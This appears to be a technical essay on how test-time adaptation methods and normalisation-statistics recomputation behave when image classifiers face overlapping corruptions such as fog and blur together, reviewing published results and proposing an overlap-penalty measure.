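Mason and colleagues show this kind of loss in one CIFAR-10 neuron, whose activations they rescale to run from 0 to 1. For the class to which the neuron responds most, its activation is 1.000 on clean images, 0.998 on low-contrast images, 0.955 on blurred images and 0.638 on images with both corruptions. Testing contrast and blur only separately would not have revealed this large drop.

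Blur can also help, because blurring a noisy image averages some of the noise away. Whether the network gains depends on how much useful detail goes with it. The evidence I know of for a benefit is indirect. In *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*

In a 2023 study, a network called R-Blur, trained on images with blur and added Gaussian noise, handled noise much better than the other models tested. Blur may explain only part of this advantage, since the training also included noise.

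*Robust Scene Inference under Noise-Blur Dual Corruptions* (2022) reports 41.18% accuracy on single exposures with both noise and blur, using bird photographs from the CUB-200 dataset. Removing the noise raised accuracy to 43.34%, removing the blur lowered it to 39.13%, and removing both gave 42.95%. The paper's explanation is that deblurring models handle only blur. Sharpening an image can also sharpen its noise, so removing one corruption may make the other worse.

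How corruptions interact depends on the model as well as the images. In *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026) studied robot-control models under six visual disturbances, including all 15 pairs. They estimated how much removing one disturbance would reduce the risk of failure, then compared the sum of two such estimates with the estimate for removing both. For the model OpenVLA, removing both often helped far more than the sum suggested, but the two figures were closer for another model, π0.5.

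That gap needn't mean that the disturbances interact in the sense used here. OpenVLA failed in 85% of episodes with altered lighting and 96% with an altered viewpoint. If it almost always fails with both, correcting only the lighting raises success to 4% and correcting only the viewpoint raises it to 15%, while correcting both restores normal performance. The fixed-fraction rule predicts the same pattern.

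### Training on single corruptions, testing on combinations

Mason and colleagues used their six corruptions and 160 combinations to test whether a network trained on corruptions separately, such as fog and blur, can cope with images that combine them. The networks don't update on test images, so the robustness they measured comes from training, not test-time adaptation.

There were three datasets: EMNIST, with 47 classes of handwritten characters; CIFAR-10; and FaceScrub, with photographs of 388 people. Mason and colleagues compared three ways of training:

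- Ordinary training minimises the average classification error over all seven kinds of training image, clean and singly corrupted.
- Contrastive training adds a loss that pulls together the network's internal representations of the same picture under different corruptions. The aim is invariance, meaning that the representation stays the same whatever the corruption.
- Modular training starts with a network trained on clean images and freezes it. A separate module for each corruption then learns to turn the representation of a corrupted image back into that of the clean one. For a combination, the network applies the relevant modules in sequence.

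On test images with one corruption, all three methods came close to the accuracy of a clean-trained network on clean images. With ordinary and contrastive training, accuracy was far above chance on pairs of corruptions and fairly good on triples, but it kept falling as corruptions accumulated and rarely exceeded chance with five or six. Neither of these two methods matched clean accuracy on any pair, including pairs such as inversion and rotation that destroy no information.

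The fixed-fraction reference predicts accuracy poorly here. If the networks kept 97% of their above-chance accuracy under each corruption, it would predict that they keep 0.97⁶, or 83%, under six. The networks had learned to handle each corruption so well that their scores on single corruptions were almost useless for predicting the drop in accuracy on large combinations.

Contrastive training improved only slightly on ordinary training, with the largest gain on CIFAR-10. The modular networks had the highest average accuracy in every comparison except pairs on FaceScrub, where contrastive training was marginally ahead. Mason and colleagues also scored neurons' invariance, meaning how similarly they responded to the different single corruptions. On EMNIST, invariance had no meaningful correlation with accuracy on combinations, but accuracy correlated strongly with how closely a neuron's response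 to a combination matched its response to one of the component corruptions. The other datasets mostly showed the same trends, although invariance correlated positively with accuracy on combinations for ordinary training on CIFAR-10.

The advantage of modules is less certain than the main comparison suggests. Mason and colleagues ran three random seeds and chose the one with the "most pedagogical results" for the main text. Another seed gave better modular results for CIFAR-10 images with five corruptions and substantially worse ones for FaceScrub, mainly because the modules ended up in different layers. The method also requires information about which corruptions an image has, which would not be available for an ordinary phone photo. Both modular and contrastive training need clean and corrupted versions of the same picture.

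They also tried removing the corruptions from the image itself with a chain of separate networks. This did relatively poorly on pairs and triples of corruptions, partly because the order of the networks mattered, but it often beat all three main methods on larger combinations.

The results also don't rule out invariance as a strategy. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models* (2025), which covers more than 5,000 trained models, reports that Attribute Invariant Networks improved accuracy on new combinations by 23.43% over baselines. These networks add 16% to the number of parameters, compared with 600% for fully separated networks. The paper doesn't study stacked corruptions, but it suggests that how a network is made invariant matters.

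### Several shifts between training and test

Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, asked a broader version of the question. They evaluated 26 algorithms on 168 pairs of training and test data from eight datasets, and trained over 100,000 models. Most of their shifts come from skewed training data rather than damaged test images. They used three kinds, which are easy to picture with birds:

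- In a spurious correlation, nearly all the training herons stand in water and nearly all the gulls are against the sky. The test data break this link.
- In low data drift, only a few training photographs were taken at dusk, but dusk is common in the test data.
- In an unseen data shift, no training photographs were taken at dusk.

For each of five datasets with labelled attributes, such as object colour or hair style, 9 single shifts and 24 combinations of shifts were built, giving 165 pairs of training and test data. The other three pairs came from real collections of wildlife, satellite and tumour images, in which several shifts occur naturally.

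Most algorithms did worse under concurrent shifts than under single ones, and accuracy generally fell as shifts were added. This comparison rests mainly on two datasets, dSprites (simple coloured shapes) and CelebA (faces), because Jeon and colleagues could keep the training sets about the same size only for those two. Sizes varied too much in the other datasets. For example, SmallNorb, a collection of toy photographs, had 127 training images for a spurious correlation and 1,600 for low data drift.

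The main exception was spurious correlation, the hardest of the three shifts. It was harder even than the other two combined, and adding another shift to it barely lowered accuracy further. In the invented example, the pair would score close to 60%, about the same as the harsher corruption alone. This is possibly because a network that identifies herons by the water around them makes little use of the plumage, so unfamiliar plumage has little effect on its accuracy.

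Jeon and colleagues also compared remedies. These average accuracies, in per cent, combine single and concurrent shifts for the five controlled datasets:

| Approach | Controlled, from scratch | Controlled, pre-trained | Real-world, from scratch | Real-world, pre-trained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain ResNet18 | 62.43 | 81.53 | 53.91 | 61.64 |
| Four augmentation methods, average | 69.84 | 83.71 | 51.22 | 68.29 |

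Augmentation means altering training images, for instance by recolouring or cropping them. On the controlled datasets, it improved on a plain ResNet18 trained from scratch by about 7 points, while pre-training on ImageNet improved on it by 19. On the real-world datasets, the network scored lower with augmentation alone than with neither method. Large pre-trained models used without further training, including CLIP and GPT-4o, averaged 82.31% on the controlled datasets but 32.18% on the real-world ones.

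Methods that helped with one kind of shift tended to help with the others, even when designed for only one. This gives some reason to hope that a method developed on single corruptions will also work on pairs, but these methods all learned from labelled training data. An adaptation method has to learn from the foggy, blurred test images without labels, using the predictions of a model that may already get most of them wrong.

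## Running adaptation on overlapping corruptions

To test whether a method can learn anything useful from such predictions, we need to measure the model's accuracy, with and without adaptation, on photographs that have both fog and motion blur. We also need the method's gains on fog alone and on blur alone.

### A comparison for one pair

Take fog and motion blur at severity 5, applied to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs. A sound comparison could go like this:

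1. Choose the method's settings, such as its learning rate, without using the labels of the test images.
2. Run the unadapted model on four versions of the photographs: fog, blur, fog then blur, and blur then fog.
3. Run the adaptation method on fog alone and on blur alone, at the same severities as in the pair.
4. Run it on both orders of the pair and keep the two results apart.
5. Repeat this for other pairs, and report the gain on each pair before taking any average.

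Every run should start from a fresh copy of the trained model, as in Guha Majumdar and Saha's main comparison. In a second experiment, they instead ran Tent on a stream of six corruptions without resetting the model. Its accuracy on Gaussian noise was 74.37% the first time and 76.37% the second, after 160 batches of other corruptions. A run on fog and blur that began with a model already adapted to fog could likewise be more accurate than one that began with a fresh copy.

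The order of the images and the batch size should stay fixed too. *SPeaR* (2026), which introduces a new adaptation method, uses a shared random seed so that every method receives the images in the same order. Batch size affects methods differently. Guha Majumdar and Saha tested six corruptions at two severities and found that the average accuracy of normalisation-statistics adaptation rose from 82.27% with batches of 32 to 83.62% with batches of 512. Tent's peaked at 85.06% with batches of 128 and fell to 84.77% at 512, possibly because larger batches mean fewer updates.

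Settings are harder to choose. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) reports that the usual ways of choosing them can reduce accuracy. They are hard to choose well even with the test labels, because each batch changes the model that processes the next one. *SPeaR* runs the competing methods with their published settings, which avoids tuning on the test set. But if those settings come from work on single corruptions, a learning rate too high for harder images could partly explain a poor result on pairs. Another option is to tune on pairs of the four extra corruption types, using labelled photographs from outside the test set.

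### The overlap penalty

One number can summarise how much less a method gains on a pair than on its parts:

overlap penalty = (gain on A + gain on B) / 2 − gain on A and B together.

Some invented accuracies, in per cent, show how it works:

| Images | Unadapted model | Adapted model | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fog | 60 | 80 | +20 |
| Motion blur | 70 | 82 | +12 |
| Fog then blur | 45 | 55 | +10 |
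| Blur then fog | 42 | 56 | +14 |

The mean gain on fog and blur separately is 16 points, so the penalty is 6 points for fog then blur and 2 points for blur then fog. Adaptation still helps in both orders, but less than it does on single corruptions. For three overlapping corruptions, we would average the three component gains.

The penalty should be reported alongside the gains, because a method that loses 3 points on fog, on blur and on the pair has a penalty of zero even though it makes results worse in all three cases. Small penalties also deserve little weight, because they may come from sampling error. If adaptation changes whether the answer is right on about a fifth of 10,000 photographs, the standard error of the penalty is around half a point, not counting variation between runs.

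A less obvious problem is that harder images leave more accuracy to recover, so we might expect adaptation to gain more on the pair than on either corruption alone, even if overlap makes adaptation somewhat harder. We can judge how large this effect could be by looking at how gains grow with severity on images with one corruption.

### What single corruptions lead us to expect

Guha Majumdar and Saha ran three methods on all 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C, with 10,000 images per condition and batches of 200. Their network was a WideResNet-28-10, a wide residual network. Averaged over the conditions, Tent gained 13.29 points over the unadapted model, normalisation-statistics adaptation gained 12.17, and their version of EATA gained 12.25.

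The page *Tent Example* gives a clean accuracy of 94.78% for the default network of this architecture in RobustBench, the collection from which Guha Majumdar and Saha took theirs. Assuming that it is the same network, we can also work out how much of the accuracy lost to corruption Tent recovered:

| Severity | Unadapted accuracy (%) | Gain, normalisation alone | Gain, EATA version | Gain, Tent | Share of loss Tent recovered |
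|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 86.90 | 3.47 | 3.51 | 3.97 | 50% |
| 2 | 81.34 | 6.99 | 7.05 | 7.78 | 58% |
| 3 | 74.92 | 11.58 | 11.63 | 12.63 | 64% |
| 4 | 67.64 | 15.74 | 15.84 | 17.15 | 63% |
| 5 | 56.49 | 23.07 | 23.20 | 24.93 | 65% |

Tent's gain in points doubles between severities 3 and 5, while the share of lost accuracy it recovers hardly changes. If it handled a pair of corruptions as well as a single strong one, its gain on the pair would probably exceed the mean gain on the components, and the penalty would be negative. A method can therefore be less effective on the pair even when the penalty is zero. In the invented example, with a clean accuracy of 95%, the method recovers 57% of the lost accuracy on fog and 48% on blur, but only 20% on fog then blur. I would report this share next to the penalty.

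Gains also depend heavily on the kind of corruption. Tent gained 27.95 points on noise and 15.42 on blur, but 8.37 on digital corruptions and 5.10 on weather. The largest gains came where the unadapted model was weakest. On impulse noise at severity 5, the hardest condition, Tent raised accuracy from 27.08% to 66.96%. So when a pair combines snow with motion blur, the gains on each alone may differ widely, and a positive penalty could mean only that adaptation helps the pair about as much as it helps snow alone.

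Tent did harm in six mild conditions: brightness at severities 1 to 3, and fog, contrast and defocus blur at severity 1. The other two methods also did harm on fog at severity 2. On brightness at severity 1, normalisation alone accounts for 0.79 of the 1.14 points that Tent lost, so most of the damage came from replacing the stored statistics. Tests of overlap at severity 5 would miss this harm. Mild fog with a slight change in brightness would be a good pair to add, since adaptation did harm on each alone.

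The EATA version did almost nothing beyond recomputing the normalisation statistics, and its accuracy differed from that of normalisation alone by 0.09 points on average. Guha Majumdar and Saha attribute this to its filter for unreliable images, but its rule against redundant images seems a likelier cause. That rule skips an image if its output has a cosine similarity above 0.05 with the running average of the outputs already used. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and 0 when they have no overlap.) If the average gives ten classes equal probability, every output has a similarity of at least 1/√10, or about 0.32, so the rule skips every image. CIFAR-10's classes are equally common, so the average may well be close to even after the first batch, and learning would then almost stop. With 1,000 classes the minimum falls to about 0.03, so some images could pass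 a limit of 0.05. This result is therefore weak evidence about EATA with a looser limit.

Guha Majumdar and Saha warn against ranking the three methods because the 95% confidence intervals for their gains overlap. Tent's interval runs from 10.28 to 16.29 points, and that of normalisation alone from 9.40 to 15.10. But these intervals mostly reflect how much gains vary across conditions, and all three methods share that variation. Tent beat the EATA version by 1.04 points on average, and the average absolute difference was 1.08. Because these two figures are so close, Tent can hardly ever have been behind by much. Its advantage looks small but fairly consistent, at least for this network.

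### BoTTA's overlap test

Danilowski and colleagues tested five methods (Tent, SAR, SHOT, NOTE and T3A) on their hand-picked pairs and triples at severity 5. They used batches of 64, ran each experiment with five random seeds, and took the median. Every method became less accurate as they added corruptions. SHOT was the most accurate throughout, but its accuracy fell from 79.9% with one corruption to 39.1% with three. In the accompanying discussion, they give no other accuracies for this experiment and don't separate the combinations, name the network or list the single corruptions behind the 79.9%.

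In another of their experiments, a ResNet-26 that SHOT had adapted on 8,192 images was 2.74 times as accurate as the unadapted model on Gaussian noise and 1.39 times as accurate on fog. Given the unadapted accuracies of 26.89% and 60.55%, SHOT must have reached about 74% and 84%. The average is 79%, so the overlap test may well have used the same network and a similar number of images.

It is unclear whether the single corruptions are the same types as those in the triples. The five pairs and one triple named in the paper involve nine corruption types, and the 79.9% accuracy on single corruptions could cover these nine, all fifteen, or just a few. The choice matters because SHOT's accuracies on Gaussian noise and fog differ by about 10 points, but it probably can't explain a fall of 41 points. The results therefore support the claim that SHOT is much less accurate on these triples than on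 single corruptions.

SHOT plausibly gained less on triples than on single corruptions, but this is harder to establish. If the unadapted model only guessed on the triples, it would score 10%, and SHOT's gain would be 29 points. Its gains on single corruptions were about 47 points for Gaussian noise and 24 for fog, or 35 on average. The gain on triples would then be smaller, provided that those two corruptions are typical of the ones in the test. If most of the triples consist of milder corruptions like fog, SHOT could have gained more on triples.

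The fixed-fraction rule gives a rough estimate of the unadapted model's accuracy. With a clean accuracy of 95%, the model would have to score about 69% on each of three corruptions alone to match SHOT's 39.1% on all three together. If each corruption were as damaging as the fog, at 60.55%, the model would score about 28% on the three together. On this estimate, SHOT probably helped on average, although the rule is only a convention and some individual triples could differ. The published accuracies therefore don't show that SHOT did worse than the unadapted model.

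Danilowski and colleagues have better evidence of harm when corruptions are mixed but do not overlap, because there they compared the adapted models with the unadapted one, which they did not do in their discussion of overlap. They adapted each method on a set with 960 images from each of several single corruptions. No method improved significantly on the unadapted model, and SHOT did worse, both on the larger mixed test set and on corruptions absent from the adaptation set.

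### Adapting first, then freezing the model

BoTTA's accuracies should also be read with some care because its protocol differs from the usual one. In most papers, the model keeps adapting during the test and normalises each batch with that batch's own statistics. Danilowski and colleagues instead let a method adapt on a stored set of images, then freeze the whole model, including its normalisation statistics, and test it on a larger set with the same corruptions.

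Adapting the model and then freezing it for prediction is closer to how a phone might work. Computing updates takes memory and time, so the phone could save photographs, adapt when it has resources to spare, and use the frozen model in between. Freezing the statistics also avoids averaging over very small batches, but it removes a large part of what adaptation normally contributes during prediction. In the 2026 study, recomputing statistics from the current batch accounted for 12.17 points of Tent's 13.29-point improvement.

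Danilowski and colleagues say that their settings produce lower accuracies than other papers report. On Gaussian noise at severity 5, for example, their Tent model reached 46.18% after adapting on 8,192 images, compared with 74.37% for Tent in Guha Majumdar and Saha's stream. The two papers use different networks, so freezing may not explain the whole gap.

Small adaptation sets lower the figures further. Tent and SAR did not improve the ResNet-26 with 512 images or fewer. SHOT, after adapting on 128 noisy images, scored 45.31% on those same images but only 37.05% on the full test set, which suggests that testing on the adaptation images overstates a method's accuracy when there are few of them. Danilowski and colleagues always keep the model's final state, which isn't necessarily the best one. With a vision transformer, SHOT's accuracy on Gaussian noise fell from about 80% to 72% when the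 number of adaptation images rose from 4,096 to 8,192.

For these reasons, SHOT's 39.1% is not comparable with results from a test in which the model keeps adapting. Running both protocols on the same triples would show whether freezing the model hurts performance more when corruptions overlap.

### Sound and picture corrupted together

Maharana, Kushwaha and colleagues (2025), in *AVRobustBench*, did run the components separately, though for a different kind of overlap. They corrupted the picture and sound of video clips at the same time, for example by adding raindrops to the frames and a recording of heavy rain to the soundtrack. They tested adaptation on VGGSound-2C (14,046 clips in 309 classes) and Kinetics-2C (3,111 clips in 32 classes). The network, CAV-MAE, processes picture and sound separately before combining them. They applied 15 corruptions at severity 5 and used batches of 16.

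On Kinetics-2C, the unadapted model lost 12.64 points of accuracy when only the picture was corrupted, 7.07 when only the sound was, and 29.95 when both were. The loss was much larger with both corrupted, probably because clean sound can make up for a damaged picture, and vice versa. Fog and blur in one photograph alter the same pixels, so neither leaves an undamaged source of information.

We can calculate each method's gain over the unadapted model from the published accuracies, and then the overlap penalty, both in percentage points. READ, SuMi and AV2C are audio-visual adaptation methods, and Maharana and colleagues developed AV2C.

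| Dataset | Method | Picture only | Sound only | Both | Overlap penalty |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VGGSound-2C | Tent | −0.4 | −21.6 | −16.5 | +5.5 |
| VGGSound-2C | READ | −0.9 | +2.8 | +3.2 | −2.2 |
| VGGSound-2C | SuMi | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| VGGSound-2C | AV2C | −0.8 | +4.3 | +8.5 | −6.8 |
| Kinetics-2C | Tent | +1.0 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Kinetics-2C | READ | +1.6 | +1.3 | +4.2 | −2.7 |
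| Kinetics-2C | SuMi | +0.7 | +0.3 | +2.8 | −2.3 |
| Kinetics-2C | AV2C | +1.8 | +0.2 | +4.2 | −3.2 |

Most of the gains are small compared with the 30 points lost on each dataset, but the penalty is positive only for Tent. Maharana and colleagues write that READ does well when one part of the clip is corrupted and struggles when both are. Its accuracy is much lower with both corrupted, but its gain is larger, partly because there is more accuracy to recover. On Kinetics-2C, READ recovered 14% of the lost accuracy with both corrupted, compared with 12% when only the picture was corrupted and 18% when only the sound was, so overlap seems to have made little difference to how well it worked.

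Maharana and colleagues' explanation for READ's difficulties is also doubtful. READ adjusts the attention weights, which control how much each part of the input draws on the others. With Gaussian noise in both picture and sound, attention from sound to picture grew by about half over 100 steps, and they argue that this growing imbalance probably contributed to READ's poor performance. But on the same corruption in VGGSound-2C, READ raised accuracy from 20.39% to 38.30%, one of its largest gains.

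On VGGSound-2C, Tent did the most damage where the unadapted model was already weak. It lowered accuracy from 20.39% to 1.04% with Gaussian noise, but only from 48.46% to 47.53% with spatter. Tent also lowered accuracy from 50.48% to 28.90% when only the sound was corrupted, so the damage didn't require overlap. EATA, which also minimises entropy, raised accuracy by 7.4 points with both sound and images corrupted.

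CAV-MAE also uses layer normalisation, which computes statistics separately for each clip. Tent therefore had no batch statistics to recompute, and its results depended entirely on updates based on its own predictions.

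## Recomputing normalisation statistics

Most of Tent's gain on CIFAR-10-C came from recomputing the normalisation statistics. This step doesn't use the model's predictions, so errors in them can't affect it. We can also derive how fog and blur in the same photograph should affect it.

### From the first layer to the last

When a batch of foggy photographs arrives, the first convolution turns them into channels of activations, and the first normalisation layer rescales these with the batch's own statistics. The second convolution receives the corrected activations, and the next normalisation layer computes its statistics from that convolution's output. Each layer's statistics therefore depend on the corrections made before it.

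Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, found that recomputing the normalisation statistics raised a ResNet-50's average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 50.7%. It also reduced the errors of all 25 standard architectures they tried. They conclude that the features the network relies on must still be present in the corrupted images, since new means and variances could not have created them. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, describe how a corruption pushes activations outside the range that later layers received in training, and how recomputing the statistics brings them back.

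If the stored statistics are already suitable, replacing them can only add error. On ImageNet-V2, a set of newly collected photographs without added corruptions, Nado and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 62.02% to 58.32%. Training on a very large dataset can also remove the benefit of recomputing the statistics. Schneider and colleagues found almost no gain on ImageNet-C for a network pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, and a small loss for a larger version.

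### Two corruptions as one

Consider the simplest kind of damage, in which a corruption multiplies a channel's activations by one number and adds another. If a is the clean activation, the first corruption gives s₁a + t₁. Applying the second to that gives

s₂(s₁a + t₁) + t₂ = (s₂s₁)a + (s₂t₁ + t₂).

This is again one multiplication and one addition, so write it as Sa + T. If the clean channel has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the corrupted channel has mean Sμ + T and, for positive S, standard deviation Sσ. Normalising with these values gives

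(Sa + T − Sμ − T) / (Sσ) = (a − μ) / σ,

which is what the clean image would have given. A third or a tenth corruption of this kind would change S and T but not the result.

For example, suppose a channel has mean 10 and standard deviation 2 on clean images, and a photograph has an activation of 12, so its normalised value is 1. Suppose also that fog changes an activation a to 0.5a + 10, and blur multiplies an activation by 0.8 and subtracts 4. Fog followed by blur gives 0.4a + 4, so the photograph's activation becomes 8.8, and the channel's mean and standard deviation become 8 and 0.8. Normalising with these recomputed statistics still gives 1, whereas the stored statistics give −0.6. Blur followed by fog gives 0.4a + 8 and an activation of 12.8, but the normalised value with recomputed statistics is again 1.

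A reduction in contrast combined with an increase in brightness would fit this description exactly if both were the same for every pixel in every image and no values were clipped. In that case, the first convolution turns the change into one scale and one shift per channel, except near the image border. The first normalisation layer removes that scale and shift, so the rest of the network receives what it would have received from clean images.

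So overlap alone need not make the method fail. But the derivation assumes that S and T are the same for every image in the batch, and that the batch has roughly the same mix of classes as the training data. Real fog and motion blur satisfy the first assumption only approximately, since fog varies across the picture and blur affects edges more than plain sky.

Because the clean version of every test photograph is available, a tester can measure how good the approximation is by computing the correlation between clean and corrupted activations in each channel. The square of that correlation is the share of the corrupted channel's variance that a single scale and shift of the clean activations can account for.

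### What rescaling can't restore

Noise breaks the pattern, and it can make a harmless corruption harmful. Suppose a channel gives +1 for herons and −1 for gulls, which are equally common, so that its variance is 1 and all of it comes from the class. Compare fog that halves every activation with noise that adds a variance of 3:

| Corruption | Share of variance due to class | Class means after normalisation |
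|---|---:|---:|
| None | 1 | ±1.00 |
| Fog | 1 | ±1.00 |
| Noise | 1/4 | ±0.50 |
| Noise then fog | 1/4 | ±0.50 |
| Fog then noise | 1/13 | ±0.28 |

In every row, the normalised channel has mean 0 and variance 1, so its statistics match the clean ones. Fog alone does no harm, because normalisation undoes it. But if noise is added after the fog, normalisation amplifies the noise along with the weakened signal, so the two birds are much closer together relative to the noise. This effect comes from the overlap and depends on the order of the corruptions.

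Clipping is worse, because once a gull and a cloud are both pure white, no choice of mean and variance can separate them. Differences are lost in the same way inside the network when an activation function sets all negative values to zero.

Corruptions can also change the correlations between channels, which batch normalisation doesn't correct because it treats each channel separately. Suppose two channels are independent on clean images, each with variance 1, and fog adds the same amount to both. If that amount varies between images with the fog's thickness and has a variance of 4, each channel now has a variance of 5, and their correlation is 0.8. Normalising brings the variances back to 1 but leaves the correlation unchanged. A later filter that adds the two channels would get eight ninths of its variance from the fog's thickness. Nado and colleagues looked for this sort of mismatch near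 the output of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10-C. Recomputing the statistics brought the covariances closer to those from training, but a difference remained.

Errors left by one layer also reach the next. When Nado and colleagues recomputed the statistics only in the last normalisation layer, the model did worse than with stored statistics throughout. The earlier layers had already distorted the features in ways the last layer couldn't undo. Even with the statistics recomputed in every layer, Schneider and colleagues found that the distance between clean and corrupted statistics still correlated with the error rate.

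Because of these mechanisms, the method plausibly recovers a smaller share of lost accuracy on many pairs of corruptions than on single corruptions. It is hard to find published tests that measure the difference by applying the method to the same images with one corruption and then with two.

### When a batch holds two kinds of image

A mixed batch breaks the assumption that all images share one scale and shift. Suppose half the photographs have fog and the other half have blur, and in some channel the foggy ones have a mean of 0 and the blurred ones a mean of 4, each with a variance of 1. The pooled mean is 2. Every group mean lies 2 away from it, so the pooled variance is

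1 + 2² = 5.

After normalisation, the groups have means of about −0.89 and +0.89 and standard deviations of 0.45, whereas separate statistics would have given each group a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Four fifths of the channel's variance comes from the difference between the two corruptions. In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) describe a related mismatch, in which statistics estimated on one corruption don't suit an image with another.

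As a control experiment, Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C together. Recomputing the statistics then raised accuracy only from 38.9% to 39.1%, compared with a gain of 11.5 points when each condition had its own batches. Adachi and colleagues also tested an intermediate case. Recomputing the statistics raised accuracy by 11.1 points with each type and severity separate, 8.6 points with the five severities of one type mixed, and 0.7 points with everything mixed. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from mixing corruption types rather than severities.

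Mixing corruptions within a batch can also turn the gain from recomputing statistics into a loss. In *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2025), batches of 64 ImageNet-C images drew on all 15 corruptions at severity 5, and shared statistics lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 25.64% to 18.72%. With the same kind of mixing on CIFAR-10-C, shared statistics still raised accuracy from 57.39% to 61.96%. Nado and colleagues report that recomputed statistics beat stored ones even with up to 19 corruption types at once, but they used batches of 500. That comparison also measures calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy), which can improve when accuracy doesn't.

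### Three replies to mixed batches

Adachi and colleagues proposed CAFe for mixed streams, aligning covariances as well as means and variances. Before deployment, CAFe stores the mean and covariance of the training images' final features. At test time, it updates the feature extractor so that each batch's features match these statistics. The update also uses a second objective that, like SHOT's, favours confident but varied predictions. A batch of 256 images is too small to estimate how 2,048 features vary together, so CAFe sorts them into 128 groups of correlated features and aligns each group separately.

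Most of CAFe's advantage seems to come from its second objective. On fully mixed ImageNet-C, that objective alone reached 46.52%. Aligning each feature separately raised this to 47.19%, and including correlations raised it to 48.55%. Correlations therefore added 1.4 points here, compared with 0.5 on separate corruptions. CAFe also needs statistics from the training data, which a phone with only the trained model wouldn't have.

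Jiang and colleagues' method, FIND, splits the batch into clusters instead. At each normalisation layer, it represents each image by its channel means, links it to the most similar other image, and treats connected images as a cluster. It then normalises each cluster with a blend of 20% cluster statistics and 80% stored statistics.

Blending each cluster's mean with the stored mean also helps preserve the differences between classes. In a test with 15 corruptions and 10 classes, the number of clusters was close to 15 in the middle layers but close to 10 in the deep ones, where images seem to group by class. If a cluster contained only herons, subtracting its full mean would remove what distinguishes them from other classes. With a stored mean of 10 and a heron mean of 12, the blended mean is 10.4, so subtracting it preserves 1.6 of the original difference of 2.

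MoETTA, from Fan and colleagues, gives different images different parameters instead of changing the normalisation statistics. At each layer normalisation layer, a small router picks one of several "experts" for every image and adds that expert's learned adjustments to the original scale and shift. The method is motivated by the idea that different corruptions call for different updates. When Fan and colleagues adapted a model with Tent to each of the 15 corruptions separately, the directions in which its parameters moved had an average cosine similarity of 0.69. This corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so the updates were more aligned than opposed on average, although in some cases the similarity was close to zero.

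The main results on mixed streams, as accuracies in per cent, are as follows:

| Method | Test set | Network | Unadapted | Shared batch statistics | Method's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CAFe | CIFAR-10-C | ResNet-26 | 63.46 | 67.62 | 70.06 |
| CAFe | ImageNet-C, all severities | ResNet-50 | 39.16 | 39.85 | 48.55 |
| FIND | CIFAR-10-C | ResNet-50 | 57.39 | 61.96 | 71.54 |
| FIND | ImageNet-C, severity 5 | ResNet-50 | 25.64 | 18.72 | 29.21 |
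| MoETTA | ImageNet-C, severity 5 | ViT-B/16 | 55.52 | – | 67.20 |

The rows use different networks and corruption severities, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Tent reached 63.20% in MoETTA's test, so the experts and MoETTA's other changes account for the remaining 4 points of improvement.

None of these results comes from images with overlapping corruptions. Of the three methods, CAFe is the one there is clearest reason to expect to help with them, because correlations can change even when every image has the same fog and blur. FIND's clusters address a problem that such a batch doesn't have. They may do no harm, since FIND also beat shared statistics (31.78% to 27.97%) when each ImageNet-C batch had only one corruption.

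### Few images, or no batch statistics

A phone may have only a few photographs to work with. Schneider and colleagues therefore blend the new statistics with the stored ones:

mean used = (N × stored mean + n × batch mean) / (N + n),

and likewise for the variance. Here n is the number of test images, and N says how many images the stored statistics should count as. Without the blend (N = 0), about 8 images were needed to match the unadapted ResNet-50 and 16 to 32 to get nearly the full benefit. With N = 16, even a single image helped.

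Overlapping corruptions could increase the error from this compromise. With N = 16 and n = 8, two thirds of any shift in the mean remains uncorrected. If fog moves a channel's mean from 10 to 15, the blended value is 11.7, which is 3.3 too low. If blur then moves the mean to 20, the error grows to 6.7. A value of N chosen using single corruptions may therefore be too large for pairs.

Another option is to save the statistics. Nado and colleagues computed them on the first 500 images of each condition and reused them for the rest, with very little loss in performance. Freezing the statistics, as BoTTA does, need not reduce performance much if the corruption stays the same.

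Layer normalisation doesn't depend on batch size, and other images can't distort its statistics. It rescales the channels of one image together, so it removes a scale and shift that all channels share, however many corruptions produced them. Unlike batch normalisation, it can't remove a scale and shift that differ between channels. Group normalisation is similar but works on subsets of channels. Schneider and colleagues compared versions of ResNet-50 and found that the better choice depends on the stream. With separate corruptions, the batch-normalised network with new statistics had a clearly lower error than the group-normalised one. On the shuffled set, the batch-normalised network reached 39.1% and the group-normalised network 42.7%. The result for separate corruptions seems more relevant to a stream in which every photograph has the same fog and blur.

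The type of normalisation matters more than whether the network is a transformer. Jiang and colleagues also tested EfficientViT, a vision transformer with batch normalisation. Shared statistics lowered its accuracy on mixed ImageNet-C from 26.05% to 20.06%, a drop similar to the ResNet-50's. By contrast, Tent gained 7.7 points on a mixed stream in MoETTA's test with ViT-B/16, which uses layer normalisation.

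With layer normalisation, any such gain has to come from learning new values of γ and β. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, tried this on CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with text descriptions. Updating the normalisation layers raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C, with one corruption per image, but barely helped on sketches, artistic renditions and other natural shifts:

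| Method | ImageNet-C (%) | Natural shifts (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unadapted CLIP | 25.51 | 57.20 |
| Tent | 26.94 | 57.55 |
| SAR | 31.62 | 57.47 |
| DeYO | 34.98 | 57.86 |

All three methods update normalisation layers by minimising entropy, yet their gains on ImageNet-C range from 1.4 to 9.5 points. They differ mainly in which images they use for these updates. DeYO filters images by entropy, as SAR does, and also checks whether cutting up the object in an image changes the prediction.

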